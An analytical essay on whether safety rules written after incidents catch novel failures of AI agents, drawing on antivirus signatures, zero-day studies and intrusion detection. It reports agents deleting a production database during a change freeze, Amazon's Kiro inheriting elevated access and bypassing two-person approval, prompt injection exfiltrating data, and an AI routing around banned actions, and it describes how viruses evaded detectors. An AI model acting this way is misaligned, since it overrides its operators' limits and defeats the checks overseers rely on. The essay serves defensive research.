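# Safety rules written after incidents and the failures of AI agents that no one has seen before

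## Rules from past incidents and rules from foresight

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or using websites, over many steps. When agents fail, as with other technology, somebody usually writes a rule to prevent a repeat, which may be a prohibition, a test or a detector. Aviation, nuclear power and computer security have worked partly in this way for decades. Rules written after incidents address problems that really happened, but a rule based on one incident may do nothing to prevent a different one.

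In an invented example, a company lets an agent tidy up its computer systems, and the agent deletes a database that several teams share. The company adds a rule that agents may not delete databases. A month later, another agent loading test data overwrites the same database, destroying the data again without breaking the rule.

This could be bad luck or careless drafting. If it is systematic, rules of this kind will regularly miss new failures in capable agents, and it matters whether other methods work better: detecting abnormal behaviour, limiting what an agent can access, and testing what a model can do before anyone uses it.

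The first half of the example resembles a real case. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed agent events that includes this case.

### From incident to rule

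An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or exceeded its permissions. A near miss is an event in which harm could have happened but did not. Either one leads to a useful rule only if several conditions are met.

An incident can lead to a safety rule only if somebody notices it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The paper also notes that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. If an agent almost wipes a database and fails only because its connection drops, the near miss will probably not lead to a new rule.

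Next, someone has to report the event, and whether they do depends on how the rules define an incident. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already occurred.

The next step is diagnosis, which affects what rule gets written. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort causes into system factors (training, the developer's standing instructions, the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent meets) and cognitive errors (such as misreading a request). In the invented case, all three might have contributed. The standing instructions told the agent to clean up aggressively, its login let it delete shared data, and it mistook the shared database for a test copy. An investigator who stops at the instructions will rewrite them, while one who stops at the login will remove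 the agent's power to change shared data, which would also have prevented the overwriting.

Ezell and colleagues make a similar point with a case in which malicious text on a web page tricks an agent into sending out private data. The developer can screen the agent's input better or block the page. To choose well between them, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools. Public incident databases usually lack the most sensitive of this material, such as the agent's written reasoning.

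Finally, something has to enforce the rule. This can be a sentence in the agent's instructions, a monitor (a program or model that reviews the agent's actions and can flag or block them), or a limit on the agent's permissions. The Replit case suggests that an instruction may not be enough, since the agent did something the freeze already prohibited. Better enforcement would have helped there, but not in the invented example, where every agent obeyed the company's new rule.

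### How general to make the rule

Before enforcing anything, somebody has to decide how widely to word the rule, and this choice largely fixes what the rule will catch. After the deletion the company could have:

- blocked the exact command that the agent ran, which leaves every other way of deleting a database open;
- forbidden the deletion of databases by any means, which leaves overwriting open;
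- forbidden anything that destroys shared data beyond recovery, which covers overwriting, but only if some person or program can tell in time what is beyond recovery;
- demanded a person's approval for every change to shared data, which covers nearly everything, routine work included.

The last of these rules is so broad that it would interrupt people all day. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who check automated recommendations come to accept them without real scrutiny. Narrow rules are easy to write and test, and they don't get in anyone's way, so companies will probably drift towards them.

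The basic argument against relying on such rules is that a list of forbidden actions covers only the actions its writers thought of. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covered AI safety, adds a reason to expect the gaps to matter, which is that an AI blocked from one action may look for a similar one that is still allowed. In its example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin, so its programmers attach a penalty to that. The AI turns to cocaine, and they penalise the other listed drugs. It then starts looking for a new drug that is not on the list. After further patches, it considers paying humans to administer the heroin, and later running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily.

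In round *i*, the AI's preferences, Uᵢ, lead it to its best available option, Xᵢ, which people find bad. They add a penalty, Pᵢ, and the AI behaves well for a while. Then it becomes more capable and gains more options. Its new best option, Xᵢ₊₁, closely resembles Xᵢ but differs just enough to escape Pᵢ.

This holds only when the system searches for whatever serves its goal, the domain has too many options for anyone to list all those close to the banned one, and the designers lack an exact definition of a good outcome. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square is complete, because one can check the other eight squares and see that none is a near-copy of the centre. No one can check every alternative in a company's computer systems this way. The problem can also arise when an agent isn't looking for a way round the rule. The agent that overwrote the database was not trying to delete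 anything, but its ordinary work caused the same damage.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that nobody sensible would build an AI to maximise something minus a list of improvised penalties, because the plan looks doomed from the start. The objection seems fair about the goals that developers train into a model, but it is less reassuring about agents already in use, because companies do restrict them with lists of forbidden commands.

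Listing failures in advance does not remove the difficulty either. In April 2025 Microsoft published a largely forward-looking catalogue of ways agents could fail. Its announcement, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), describes the catalogue as a mixture of novel and existing failures. The company's red team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, then spent a year working on agents in actual use. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that this work confirmed some of the predictions, falsified others, and revealed failures that nobody on the team had anticipated. The new edition has seven more categories. Sidhu and colleagues still list forecasting novel failure modes as an open problem in their field.

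Incident records can reveal failures that foresight misses. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 constructed tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The registry contains 92 safety failures that no attacker triggered, and 87 of those did real harm. InjecAgent is meant to test only attacks, but a developer who relied on it alone would not have prepared for these failures. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of 547 confirmed failures of coding agents, likewise found that the most consequential ones arose during ordinary tasks rather than through misuse.

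### Four approaches

Methods for catching or preventing bad behaviour differ in what someone has to know beforehand. Four of them matter for agents, and the case of the overwritten database shows how they differ.

A signature is a pattern taken from a known harmful case, which a detector uses to recognise that case if it recurs. Antivirus software is the classic example. A signature for the delete command will not match a command that overwrites data.

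Anomaly detection flags behaviour that departs from a model of what is normal. It will flag the overwrite if agents hardly ever replace whole databases in their usual work, but not if they do so every night. It will also flag harmless jobs that happen to be rare.

Specification-based detection flags behaviour that departs from a written statement of what the agent may do. Suppose the statement allows an agent to read a shared database and add rows to it. Overwriting existing rows would then be flagged, even if the person who wrote the statement never thought of it. The difficulty is in writing the statement, which is manageable for an agent that processes refunds and much harder for one whose job is to "tidy up our systems".

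The term "capability-based" has two meanings. In computer security, a capability is a right to use a resource, and a capability-based method restricts what a program can reach or change, whatever it tries to do. A plainer name for this restriction is an access limit. If an agent's login can only read a shared database, an attempt to overwrite data fails, and so does every other change made through that login, including kinds nobody has imagined. In AI policy, a capability is something a model can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. The developer tests the model and acts on the result before any incident occurs.

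An access limit requires knowing what is worth protecting, and a capability threshold requires knowing which abilities are dangerous, but neither requires a description of the particular failure. These rules can still fail if the agent gets hold of a different login or has a dangerous ability that the developer did not test for.

### Three grades of novelty

A novel failure is one that the existing rules do not cover. Whether a method can handle such a failure depends a good deal on how new the failure is, so it helps to separate three grades of novelty.

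The mildest is a variant of a known failure, like overwriting after deleting. Here a better-worded rule would have been enough.

A known behaviour can also appear in a new setting or at a new scale. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 modes of failure and found every mode both where people took part in each step and where the agent worked largely by itself. Greater autonomy changed the form of the failures. The high-autonomy cases included actions that no one could undo and harm to people who had never used the agent. In one incident they recount, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed the two-person approval required for changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Software with too much access is a long-standing problem in computer security, but a rule about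 deleting databases would not have prevented this outage.

The last grade is a kind of failure that no one had described, so examples exist only in hindsight. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (2017), a report on nuclear safety, mentions mad cow disease as a phenomenon that was not yet part of anyone's model of the world. Wording a rule more broadly is of little use here, because its author does not know how to broaden it. If anything helps, it will be a method that does not depend on naming the failure.

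Safety researchers have made similar distinctions before. The Swedish report cites Ron Westrum, who described three kinds of threat: regular threats, for which an organisation can prepare a standard response; irregular threats, such as the Apollo 13 accident, which call for improvisation; and "unexampled events", which force people to change their whole picture of the situation. Zvi Lanir distinguished situational surprise, which fits a person's existing model of the world, from fundamental surprise, which shows that model to be wrong. Both schemes describe novelty from the point of view of the people who have to respond. An event can surprise those people completely even if someone elsewhere has described it in print, so evidence that the people in charge had not foreseen it does not establish that no one had.

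Even skilled people can do badly when no rule covers their situation. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005), written for NASA, examines how pilots cope with emergencies. According to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, NASA's review of voluntary reports found that crews handled over 86% of emergencies well when a checklist existed, and only about 7% when none did. The Swedish report concludes that a lack of anticipation matters much more than the severity of the threat. That conclusion is probably too strong, since emergencies without a checklist may also be harder, and voluntary reports are not a random sample. Still, the gap is very large, and it counts in favour of prepared rules as much as against them, because the procedures usually worked where they existed.

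### How often the next incident will be new

In 1953 I. J. Good published a statistical method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how much of the danger is missing from a record of incidents. If *n* incidents are sorted into types and *s* of those types have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next incident belongs to an unseen type is roughly *s*/*n*.

If we set aside one of the *n* incidents at random, its type will be missing from the others only if that type occurred exactly once. This is true of *s* of the *n* incidents, so *s*/*n* is the share of incidents whose type would have been new to someone who knew about all the others.

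Suppose a company has logged 30 incidents. Six types have recurred and account for 21 of them, and each of the other nine incidents is the only one of its type. The next incident then has an estimated 9/30, or 30%, chance of being a type the company has never seen.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to software testing. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimated probability averaged 29.3% and the true probability averaged 27.7%. The estimate is slightly high on average, which is the safer direction, but in a single sample it can easily be too low. It matched or exceeded the true probability in only 53% of those runs.

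The estimate also depends on how broadly the types are defined. If the company merged its nine one-off types into two broader ones, with four and five incidents, no type would have only one incident and the estimate would fall to zero, even though the agents had not changed. Wang and colleagues defined their types broadly. When they checked 280 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 further incidents, all of which fitted the existing 12 modes. One of these modes, "boundary violation", covers any case where an agent reached or acted beyond what its users understood they had delegated. New incidents tend to fit types this broad, but such types do not tell a company which command to block.

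The estimate has a more serious limit for AI agents. It assumes that incidents are independent draws from one fixed population, as *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) sets out, but the population of agents keeps changing. Developers replace the models every few months and keep giving them new tools, so a record from last year describes last year's agents and may well understate how often the current ones will fail in a new way. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn of the same problem with archives that span many releases of a program.

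They add that people tend to report a defect only once, however many users encounter it, which makes common types look rare and raises the estimate. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no reason to think they cancel out. Kumar and colleagues do not calculate failure rates from their registry, because it contains only what people chose to disclose and does not count the agents that ran without trouble.

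The other limit is that the formula counts incidents but doesn't measure their severity. With a 30% chance of a new type of incident, the new types might all be nuisances, while with a 1% chance they might include the loss of every customer's records. Weighting each type by severity would help only with the types already on file, because an unseen type has no recorded severity.

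## Antivirus signatures

Antivirus companies have been writing rules, called signatures, from known malware (harmful software) since the late 1980s, and their databases now hold millions of them. Testers have measured how well the products handle malware that appeared only after the last update, and their results are good evidence of how much old rules miss.

### Making and using a signature

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. The earliest viruses made identical copies, so one sample was enough to recognise all the rest. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, describes how researchers at companies such as Symantec took advantage of this. The work goes roughly as follows:

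1. The company obtains a sample of the virus, for example from a customer with an infected computer.
2. A researcher analyses the sample and picks a sequence of bytes that occurs in every copy of the virus and, as far as anyone knows, in no other program.
3. The company searches a collection of clean files for the same sequence. If it turns up there, the researcher has to choose another.
4. The company sends the signature to its customers in an update.
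5. The scanner on each customer's computer searches files for the signature and reports any match.

Longer signatures are less likely to match a clean file by accident. In random data, the chance that a particular sequence of *k* bytes starts at a given position is 1 in 256ᵏ. A two-byte signature would appear about once in every 65,536 positions, so most large programs would contain it, while a 16-byte signature would almost never appear. Real programs aren't random, because programmers reuse code, so the check against clean files is still necessary.

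Searching whole files was slow on early computers. Researchers noticed that most viruses sat at the beginning or end of the infected program, so they had their scanners read only those parts. Later scanners examined only the code that runs when a program starts. These shortcuts worked well, but they too were rules based on past viruses. Ször and Ferrie report in *Hunting For Metamorphic* that virus writers later learned to hide the point where a virus takes control.

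### The unprotected period

A signature protects a computer only after the update arrives, so the share of attacks it misses depends on when they happen. Suppose a piece of malware attacks 100 computers a day for 100 days, and the signature reaches customers at the end of the fifth day. Then 500 of the 10,000 attacks, or 5%, come too early for the signature to stop them. For a steady attack that lasts *L* days, with a delay of *T* days, the share missed is *T*/*L*.

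Now suppose the same 10,000 attacks come in a burst, with about half on the first day and each later day bringing half as many as the day before. The first five days then contain 31/32 of the attacks, or about 97%, so a signature that is just as good and arrives just as fast is nearly useless. Counting attacks can also mislead, since a spy targeting a single company may need only one successful attack.

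Five days may be optimistic. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian organisation that tests security products, collected malware that appeared around 2 March 2012. Its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012) reports that some products still failed to detect many of the samples in June, even with access to their makers' online services.

### Cohen's proof

Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no program can determine, for every file, whether it is a virus. Such a program would have eliminated the unprotected period.

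Fred Cohen's definition of a virus was broad enough to cover programs that put altered copies of themselves into others. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and always answers correctly, either "virus" or "not a virus". A programmer can then write a new program, CV, that contains D and works like this:

- CV runs D on CV's own code.
- If D answers "virus", CV does not infect anything.
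- If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.

If D classifies CV as a virus, CV never infects anything, so D is wrong. If D classifies CV as not a virus, CV infects a program, so D is wrong again. These are the only two possible answers, so a perfect detector is impossible.

Evans reaches the same result in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* from Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no program can always determine whether another program will finish. Evans takes any program P, redirects its changes to a temporary copy of the files so that it cannot infect anything, and adds an instruction to infect a file once P has finished. The combined program is a virus only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so none can exist.

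The theorem establishes that every detector is wrong about some program, but a detector could still be right nearly all the time. A detector can also avoid one type of error entirely. If it flags every program, its false negative rate (the share of harmful cases that it lets through) is zero, and if it flags nothing, its false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags) is zero. Evans notes that antivirus companies look for a tolerable balance between the two error rates.

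The proof also allows for signatures that detect particular viruses. The sample virus in Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) marks each infected file with the first line "1234567", and checking for that line is enough to stop it. An attacker who knows about the check can change the mark to "123456". Cohen concluded that for any virus, some scheme can detect it, and that for any scheme, some virus can evade it. Theorists later constructed viruses on paper that no scheme can detect, but ordinary viruses are not like these.

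The theorem also does not apply to preventing infection without detecting it. The redirection in Evans's proof limits what a program can access. If all of a program's changes go to a temporary copy, it cannot infect anything permanently, and nobody has to determine whether it is a virus. But it also cannot save a document. Cohen had met the same difficulty, since the only policy he could prove safe was isolation, which he thought unacceptable for people who want to benefit from one another's work.

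Cohen and Evans seem to disagree about detectors that watch what a program does. Cohen argued that exact detection by behaviour is impossible too, because a virus uses the same services as legitimate software. For example, a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable programs) fits his definition of a virus when it produces a new version of itself. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behavioural detector could not be perfect. They are probably answering different questions. As Evans argues, a detector can catch a precisely defined action whenever a program attempts it, but this does not show whether the action was legitimate, which was Cohen's concern. Somebody still has to define harmful behaviour without also banning useful behaviour, and Evans agrees that this is the hard part.

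### Polymorphic viruses

Virus writers could defeat signatures just by making the copies of a virus look different from one another, without anything as exotic as CV.

Virus writers began with encryption. An encrypted virus scrambles its main body with a different key in nearly every copy and carries a short routine that unscrambles the body when the program runs. The routine did not change between copies, so researchers took their signatures from it. These signatures were short and caused more false alarms. Nachenberg and other researchers reduced the false alarms by having the scanner try to unscramble the suspected virus and check what was inside.

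A polymorphic virus also writes a new unscrambling routine for each copy, and the more complex viruses could produce too many versions for any list of fixed patterns to cover. Researchers responded at first by writing a special detection program for each virus. These programs took a lot of skilled work to write and often confused viruses with legitimate software.

Ször and Ferrie report that when testers tried scanners on viruses built with one early polymorphic engine, most scanners missed some of the infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. Even a few missed files matter, because if a user replaces only the flagged files, the missed copies keep spreading, and eventually every program on the computer can carry an infection that the scanner does not detect.

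Emulation was the better answer, because a polymorphic virus has to unscramble its body to run, however well it disguises itself. The scanner runs the suspicious program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, and searches the simulated memory for a signature of the unscrambled body. According to Nachenberg, this cut the time needed to add detection of a new polymorphic virus from days or months to minutes or hours. Researchers were still using signatures, but now took them from a part of the virus that its writer had not found a way to vary.

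Emulation can fail because the scanner has to stop at some point, and if it stops too soon, it misses viruses that start with a long run of useless instructions. Nachenberg estimated that five minutes per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no user would wait that long. Metamorphic viruses rewrote their whole body in each copy, so there was no fixed pattern to find even in memory.

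All these copies were variants of known viruses, the lowest of the three grades of novelty, but they still evaded fixed patterns. For malware with no known relatives, the industry needed methods that did not depend on matching a particular virus.

Heuristics score a file for suspicious features and flag it if the total passes a threshold. *Defenses Against Malware*, a set of Rutgers University course notes, gives the example of a program that can record keystrokes, hide windows and connect to the network. Each ability has innocent uses, but the combination is suspicious. Behaviour blocking watches a program as it runs and stops it if it does something typical of malware, such as copying itself into the folder of programs that run when the computer starts. Malware is harder to disguise from behaviour blocking, because a program that steals keystrokes has to record them however its code looks.

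The drawback of behaviour blocking is that the malware is already running before it can be blocked. In the 2012 test, AV-Comparatives found that some products warned about some of a program's changes without stopping the rest. Some malware also checks whether it is in a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain a program's actions) and does nothing harmful until it is out.

Heuristics and behaviour blocking are much broader than signatures, but unlike anomaly detection they still draw on knowledge of past malware.

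### Attacks on unknown flaws

A zero-day attack exploits a flaw in ordinary software that nobody has publicly disclosed. The software's maker has usually not fixed the flaw, and antivirus companies have no signature for the attack. For a long time nobody had good measurements of how long these attacks last, because data usually becomes available only after someone discovers them.

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for past zero-day attacks in Symantec's records of the program files, harmful or not, that consenting customers had downloaded on 11 million computers. The researchers started with publicly disclosed flaws in Windows and Windows software and looked up which malware exploited them. They then used Symantec's detection reports to identify the exact files, and searched the download records for them. If a file had reached a customer's computer before the flaw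 it exploited was disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack.

They found 18 such flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously reported a zero-day attack on 11 of them. The attacks ran for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a mean of 312 days and a median of about eight months. Antivirus companies usually release signatures for an attack only after disclosure, so the five-day delay in the invented example would be far too short for these attacks.

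The true durations may be even longer. The download records began only in February 2008, so some attacks may have started earlier than the records show. The method also misses attacks through websites and many polymorphic files. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) reports that it missed an average of eight flaws a year that Symantec's analysts already knew about. It can also find only flaws that someone eventually disclosed. But 18 flaws is a small sample, and the figures are more than a decade old, so they are better evidence that long unprotected periods happen than of how long a typical one lasts today.

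Fifteen of the 18 flaws led to attacks on fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Conficker, a self-spreading program that exploited one of the other three, infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without detection.

After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000. This comparison is rough because the researchers counted downloads before disclosure and detections afterwards, but the increase is too large to be explained entirely by that difference. Even a long unprotected period can therefore contain only a small share of the attacks. For example, if an attack reached one computer a day for 312 days and then 100 a day for a year, less than 1% of the attacks would fall before disclosure.

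How reassuring this is depends on who the early victims are. Bilge and Dumitras think most zero-day flaws are used in targeted attacks, and one of their 18 was also one of the four used in Stuxnet, a program aimed at industrial control systems. Signatures can stop most attacks and still miss the most serious ones. Good and Turing's estimate is limited by severity in the same way.

### Tests with frozen signatures

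A retrospective test directly measures how well old rules detect new malware. The tester stops updating a set of products on a chosen date, collects malware that first appears afterwards, and counts how much of it the products catch. No exact signature for this malware could exist when the updates stopped, so the products can catch it only through broader patterns, heuristics or behaviour blocking.

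AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010) covered 20 products, the 2012 test had a similar range, and its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) covered 12. In all three tests, the products had no access to their makers' online services.

| Date of last update | New samples | Methods tested | Share caught, worst to best product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2010 | 27,271, from about a week | Scanning only | 11% to 63% |
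| 1 March 2012 | 4,138, from about a day | Scanning only | 47% to 95% |
| 3 March 2015 | 1,463, from shortly after the freeze | Scanning and behaviour blocking | 47% to 99% |

The scores rise partly because the tests changed. AV-Comparatives attributes the higher scores in 2012 to a shorter collection period and to using only one sample per variant. Products do better when they are one day out of date than when they are a week out of date.

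Behaviour blocking helped some products much more than others. In an optional second part of the 2012 test, the testers ran the samples that scanning had missed. PC Tools rose from 53% to 82% and Kaspersky from 90% to 97%, while G Data, ESET and Avira did not improve.

Securelist's *The evolution of technologies used to detect malicious code*, an overview from the antivirus company Kaspersky, argues that the more programs a detection method is meant to cover, the more harmless programs it will flag. The tests support this only in part. In 2012 Qihoo had the highest scanning score, 95%, and the most false alarms, 149. But in 2010 eScan and K7 both caught 50% of the new malware, and eScan had one false alarm while K7 had 193. In 2015 Bitdefender caught 99% with nine false alarms, and Avast caught 67% with 77. Any one product can probably catch more malware by flagging programs on weaker evidence,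 but the differences in quality between products were large enough to hide the trade-off.

These scores probably overstate how well the products would handle truly new kinds of malware. Much of the malware that appears in a given week is related to earlier malware, and a sample that is new to one company can be old to another. When AV-Comparatives consulted the industry's shared data for the 2010 test, it found that some companies had seen certain files months or even years before others. A 99% score on the next few days' malware is evidence about variants and close relatives, and it would be risky to treat it as evidence about failures that no one has described. The same caution would apply if a company froze its rules for AI agents and tested them on later incidents, though the test would still be worth doing.

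Recent results of this kind are hard to find. The latest retrospective test listed in AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* is from 2015, and the organisation's current tests let products update and go online. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) ran 20 products against 10,000 samples in March 2026, and on average they protected the computer in 99.79% of cases. The testers had stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February, so the companies had about a month to write signatures for even the newest ones. The result is good evidence that products protect against malware that has been around for several weeks, but much weaker evidence about malware on its first day.

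### Why companies still use signatures

Signatures are still used because most attacks are repeats. Attackers keep using a method as long as it works on somebody. When Bilge and Dumitras finished their study, 58% of the signatures linked to the 18 flaws they studied were still detecting attacks, in some cases more than three years after disclosure.

Signature matching also takes little computation, because the scanner compares bytes and does not have to run the program. A match identifies the malware, so the user knows what to repair. False alarms are rare if the signature is long enough, which is important on a computer with hundreds of thousands of harmless files. AV-Comparatives warns that a false alarm can cause as much trouble as a real infection.

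In the 2007 column *For virus detection, don't write off signatures*, Jackson used retrospective tests to argue that heuristics alone protect a computer less well than up-to-date signatures. The comparison is a little unfair because it measures heuristics on unknown malware but signatures on known malware. Exact signatures would catch almost nothing in a retrospective test. But Jackson's advice to keep signatures up to date and treat heuristics as a backup seems right for a user who mostly faces known threats.

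Modern antivirus products combine signatures with other methods. According to the Rutgers notes, a product lets through files it knows to be safe and blocks those that match a signature. It examines the rest with heuristics, sends suspicious ones to a sandbox, and monitors programs as they run. It can also consult the company's servers, which hold more recent information and some detection rules hidden from attackers. Bilge and Dumitras suggest also using rarity, since a file that almost nobody has downloaded deserves more suspicion than a popular one.

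The 2026 test gives some idea of what the later layers add. On average, scanning recognised 91.2% of the samples without an internet connection and 96.8% with one. The testers then ran the samples that the scans had missed. Of the roughly 320 samples per product that got past the online scan, about 21 compromised the computer. Ten of the 20 products use one of the same three detection engines, so malware that gets past one of these products may well get past several.

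The Rutgers notes suggest that the most effective preventive measure may be to remove administrator rights from ordinary user accounts. Malware running in such an account, even malware no one has seen before, cannot install drivers or change system files unless it finds a way to gain further rights. It can still destroy the user's own documents.

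## Intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system monitors activity on a computer or network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in or of someone misusing their access. It can look for signatures of known attacks, as antivirus software does, or use anomaly detection. Researchers have worked on both methods since the 1980s, so this is probably the longest-running comparison of the two in any field. Anomaly detectors caught attacks that they had no signatures for, but most organisations kept relying mainly on signatures, largely because of false alarms.

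### Profiles of users

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) gave intrusion detection systems their basic design. Denning hypothesized that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system will use the system abnormally, so a program can find intruders by looking for unusual patterns of use. For example, someone with a stolen password may log in at an unusual hour, and a virus may rewrite program files much more often than users do.

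The system works from an audit log, which records who did what to which file or program, and when. It uses past records to build a profile of each user, with measures such as the number of failed logins in an hour or the processing time the user's programs take. It then compares new activity with the profile and reports large differences.

One of Denning's tests reports any value that is more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean. If a user opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold is four standard deviations, the system reports any day on which the user opens more than 80 files. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a value lies *d* or more standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/*d*², which is 1/16, or about 6%, for *d* = 4. The chance would be below 1 in 10,000 if the daily counts followed a bell curve, but people's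 use of computers is often too irregular for a designer to assume that.

The method doesn't require knowledge of the system's weaknesses or the kind of attack, so it might catch a novel one. Its weak point is the profile, because people change their habits for innocent reasons, such as a new project or new software. A system can update its profiles gradually to keep up, but a patient intruder may then be able to shift them until the intruder's activity counts as normal.

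### System calls

Programs behave more regularly than people because their code mostly stays the same, so Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) built profiles of programs in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. They monitored only programs with far-reaching access to the computer, since those can do the most damage.

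Take a program that makes these eight calls in a normal run:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

(The call mmap makes a file available in memory, and getrlimit asks how much of some resource the program may use.) For each call, the method notes which calls came one, two and three places later. After the whole sequence, the record of normal behaviour looks like this:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
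|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Now suppose that in another run the fourth call is open instead of mmap:

open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The method checks every pair of calls up to three places apart. Four pairs do not appear in the table:

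- open, with open three places later;
- read, with open two places later;
- open, with open one place later;
- open, with getrlimit two places later.

A sequence of eight calls has 18 pairs: seven one place apart, six two places apart and five three places apart. The mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%. In general, a sequence of *L* calls with a lookahead of *k* has *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs. A single changed call affects several pairs, so the method can detect quite small departures.

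Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages, chosen to cover as many normal uses as possible, and traced more than 1.5 million system calls. The record of normal behaviour, built from sequences of six calls, had only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. They then traced sendmail during attacks and a harmless fault. They also traced one attack on lpr, a printing program, and compared it with a separate record of lpr's normal behaviour.

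| Event | Mismatch rate, sequences of six calls |
|---|---|
| Attack that adds a message to a file | 4.1% |
| Attack through the error log, four runs | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Attack on the printing program | 1.4% |
| Attack through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
| Two failed attacks | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Mail-forwarding loop, caused by a mistake in the settings | 1.8% |

The method used no information about any of these attacks, and every one produced mismatches. But the forwarding loop, which nobody intended as an attack, scored higher than three of the successful attack runs. A threshold low enough to catch the mail alias attack would also flag the loop. An administrator might want to know about the loop, but the score alone does not show which event is a break-in.

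The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms. Whenever another normal message caused a mismatch, the researchers added it to the record, so normal mail was bound to score zero. In a follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) also recorded programs while people were using them for real work.

Some attacks leave the sequence of calls unchanged because the program behaves normally. Forrest and colleagues expected their detector to miss an intruder who logs in with another user's password, or one who seizes a file just before a program restricts access to it. Attackers who know what a detector treats as normal can also try to imitate that behavior.

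*Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis* (Somayaji, 2002) describes a Linux extension that uses system-call sequences to identify unusual behaviour and slow it down. This seems a sensible response to an uncertain alarm, because a short delay disrupts a legitimate program much less than a shutdown would.

### The base-rate problem

Most detectors send their alarms to a person, who has to decide whether each one is real. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how accurate a detector must be for that person to trust it.

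Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and 1,000,000 audit records a day. The site has two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. So about 20 records in a million come from intrusions, a base rate of 0.00002.

Let *I* mean that a record comes from an intrusion and *A* that the detector raises an alarm on it. The detection rate is P(*A* | *I*), the chance of an alarm given an intrusion. The false positive rate is P(*A* | not *I*). Someone looking at an alarm wants to know P(*I* | *A*), the chance that it is real, and Bayes' rule gives this as

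P(*I* | *A*) = P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) + P(not *I*) P(*A* | not *I*)].

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of only 1 in 100,000. Then

P(*I* | *A*) = 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67.

Suppose a detector checks 1,000,000 records, 20 of which show intrusions, and catches all 20. If it also raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 of the other 999,980 records, it adds about ten false alarms, so a third of its alarms are false. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which sounds very good, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 2% of its alarms are real.

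| Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 14 | 1 | 93% |

Catching more intrusions does little to make alarms more reliable. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% increases the share of real alarms from 58% to 67%, while cutting the false positive rate by 90% increases it to 93%. When intrusions are this rare, the false positive rate must be no higher than the base rate multiplied by the detection rate for at least half the alarms to be real. The same calculation applies to any detector of rare events, including those that developers now build for AI agents.

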